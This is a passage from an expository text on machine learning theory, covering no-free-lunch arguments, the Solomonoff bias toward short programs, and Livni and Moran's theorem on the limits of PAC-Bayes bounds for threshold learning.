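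Ebtekar and colleagues argue from results of this kind that a useful bias has to come from outside the data. In their earlier example, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the function f(x) = x fits, but so does another short formula, the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The cubic predicts f(0) = 9. There are only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 cubics, but exactly 361 of those cubics begin with x³ − 4x². Under a uniform prior over either set of 361, each member has a negative log probability of ln 361, or 5.9 nats. Learning theory therefore gives a reason to choose a small set, but no reason to choose the lines over these cubics.

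PAC-Bayes bounds on the generalisation gap have the same limitation. Suppose we apply one reversible change to every function in both the prior and the output density, such as flipping the predicted label on a particular half of the inputs. The KL divergence stays the same, so the bound on the gap does too, but the training loss might be very high. Because the bound doesn't favour any particular kind of function, the training loss has to reflect how well the learned functions fit the population.

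Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't tell us which biases work, because learning from experience is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, do no better than chance on the fourth, when one in nineteen survives. Selection can improve later predictions only if the original population was already biased.

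They defend a bias towards short programs. In Solomonoff induction, their ideal, every possible program makes predictions, and a program of ℓ bits has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). The total cross-entropy loss of the weighted mixture exceeds that of any ℓ-bit program by at most about ℓ ln 2 nats. For a 1,000-byte program and 60,000 binary labels, that is at most about 0.09 nats per label. No computer can run the full procedure, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output.

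The usual objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and note that any prior favours short descriptions in some code. They therefore measure length relative to all the information the designer can already access, including existing software and data. They prove that a rival can predict much better only if its code contains additional information about the data, and that no short program can reliably create such information. So they claim only that no realistic alternative is much better, not that short programs must predict well. Their result applies only to cross-entropy loss, and they show that it fails when the loss counts wrong predictions.

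No-free-lunch arguments partly answer the charge of circularity. If no bias works on every population, any explanation of generalisation has to refer to the population, so the implicit prior's dependence on it can't be the whole problem. But the implicit prior depends on the entire population without identifying which properties matter for generalisation. A preference for short programs does identify such a property, and we can check whether a particular population has it.

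### An easy task with no PAC-Bayes guarantee

The implicit prior can also fail to explain generalisation that does occur. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, study one-dimensional thresholds, where the inputs are whole numbers and the label depends only on whether the input is above an unknown cut-off. This is among the easiest tasks in learning theory. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any algorithm that picks a threshold consistent with its training set to have a population loss below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however many possible inputs there are.

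"A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework" proves that PAC-Bayes can't always establish that a trained model generalises, even when a threshold determines the labels. For any algorithm, any number of training examples and any number K, however large, there is a population labelled by a threshold for which the following holds for every prior. With probability at least 1/16 over training sets, either the KL divergence from the algorithm's output density to the prior exceeds K or the population loss exceeds 1/4.

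The theorem covers the implicit prior because we choose the algorithm first, then the population, and then the prior, so the prior can depend on the population. If the algorithm's loss is above 1/4 on at most 1% of training sets, its divergence from the implicit prior must exceed K on at least 5% of training sets. We can therefore make its mutual information as large as we like by choosing a suitable population.

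The hard population has to be chosen after the algorithm. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and an algorithm returns only thresholds that are multiples of 0.01. There are 101 possible outputs, so the divergence from a uniform prior is at most ln 101, or 4.6 nats. But if all the inputs lie between 0.30 and 0.31, with the true threshold in the middle, every possible output mislabels half the population. No single population is hard for every algorithm, because someone who knew the distribution of inputs could place 100 candidate thresholds at equally spaced percentiles and choose among them. The divergence from a uniform prior over those candidates would be at most ln 100 nats.

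Livni and Moran handle arbitrary algorithms using Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any sufficiently large structure. For every algorithm, they find a large set of inputs on which its predictions depend almost entirely on the inputs' order, not their values. The hard population is uniform on this set, with the threshold in the middle. An algorithm that predicts well on this population must have a jump in its probability of answering "above", and the jump occurs at one of the training inputs. Moving that input moves the jump, and with enough possible positions, no single prior can be close to the output densities for most of them.

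NeurIPS's published review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) includes an objection that the paper's PAC-Bayes bound was far from the tightest available. This doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns the size of the KL divergence. Any bound that becomes vacuous when the divergence is large enough will fail on some of these populations. Livni and Moran conclude that an algorithm can learn thresholds without being biased towards any prior in the PAC-Bayes sense. So a small divergence from the implicit prior is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but not necessary.

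The theorem is a weak constraint at realistic sizes, because its lower bound on the divergence grows extremely slowly with the number of possible inputs. The guaranteed size of the regular set involves taking the logarithm of that number once for each training example, then dividing by a very large factor. For 64-bit inputs and only two training examples, the repeated base-2 logarithm is 6, and the factor is more than 64 million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful PAC-Bayes guarantee for thresholds on 64-bit inputs.
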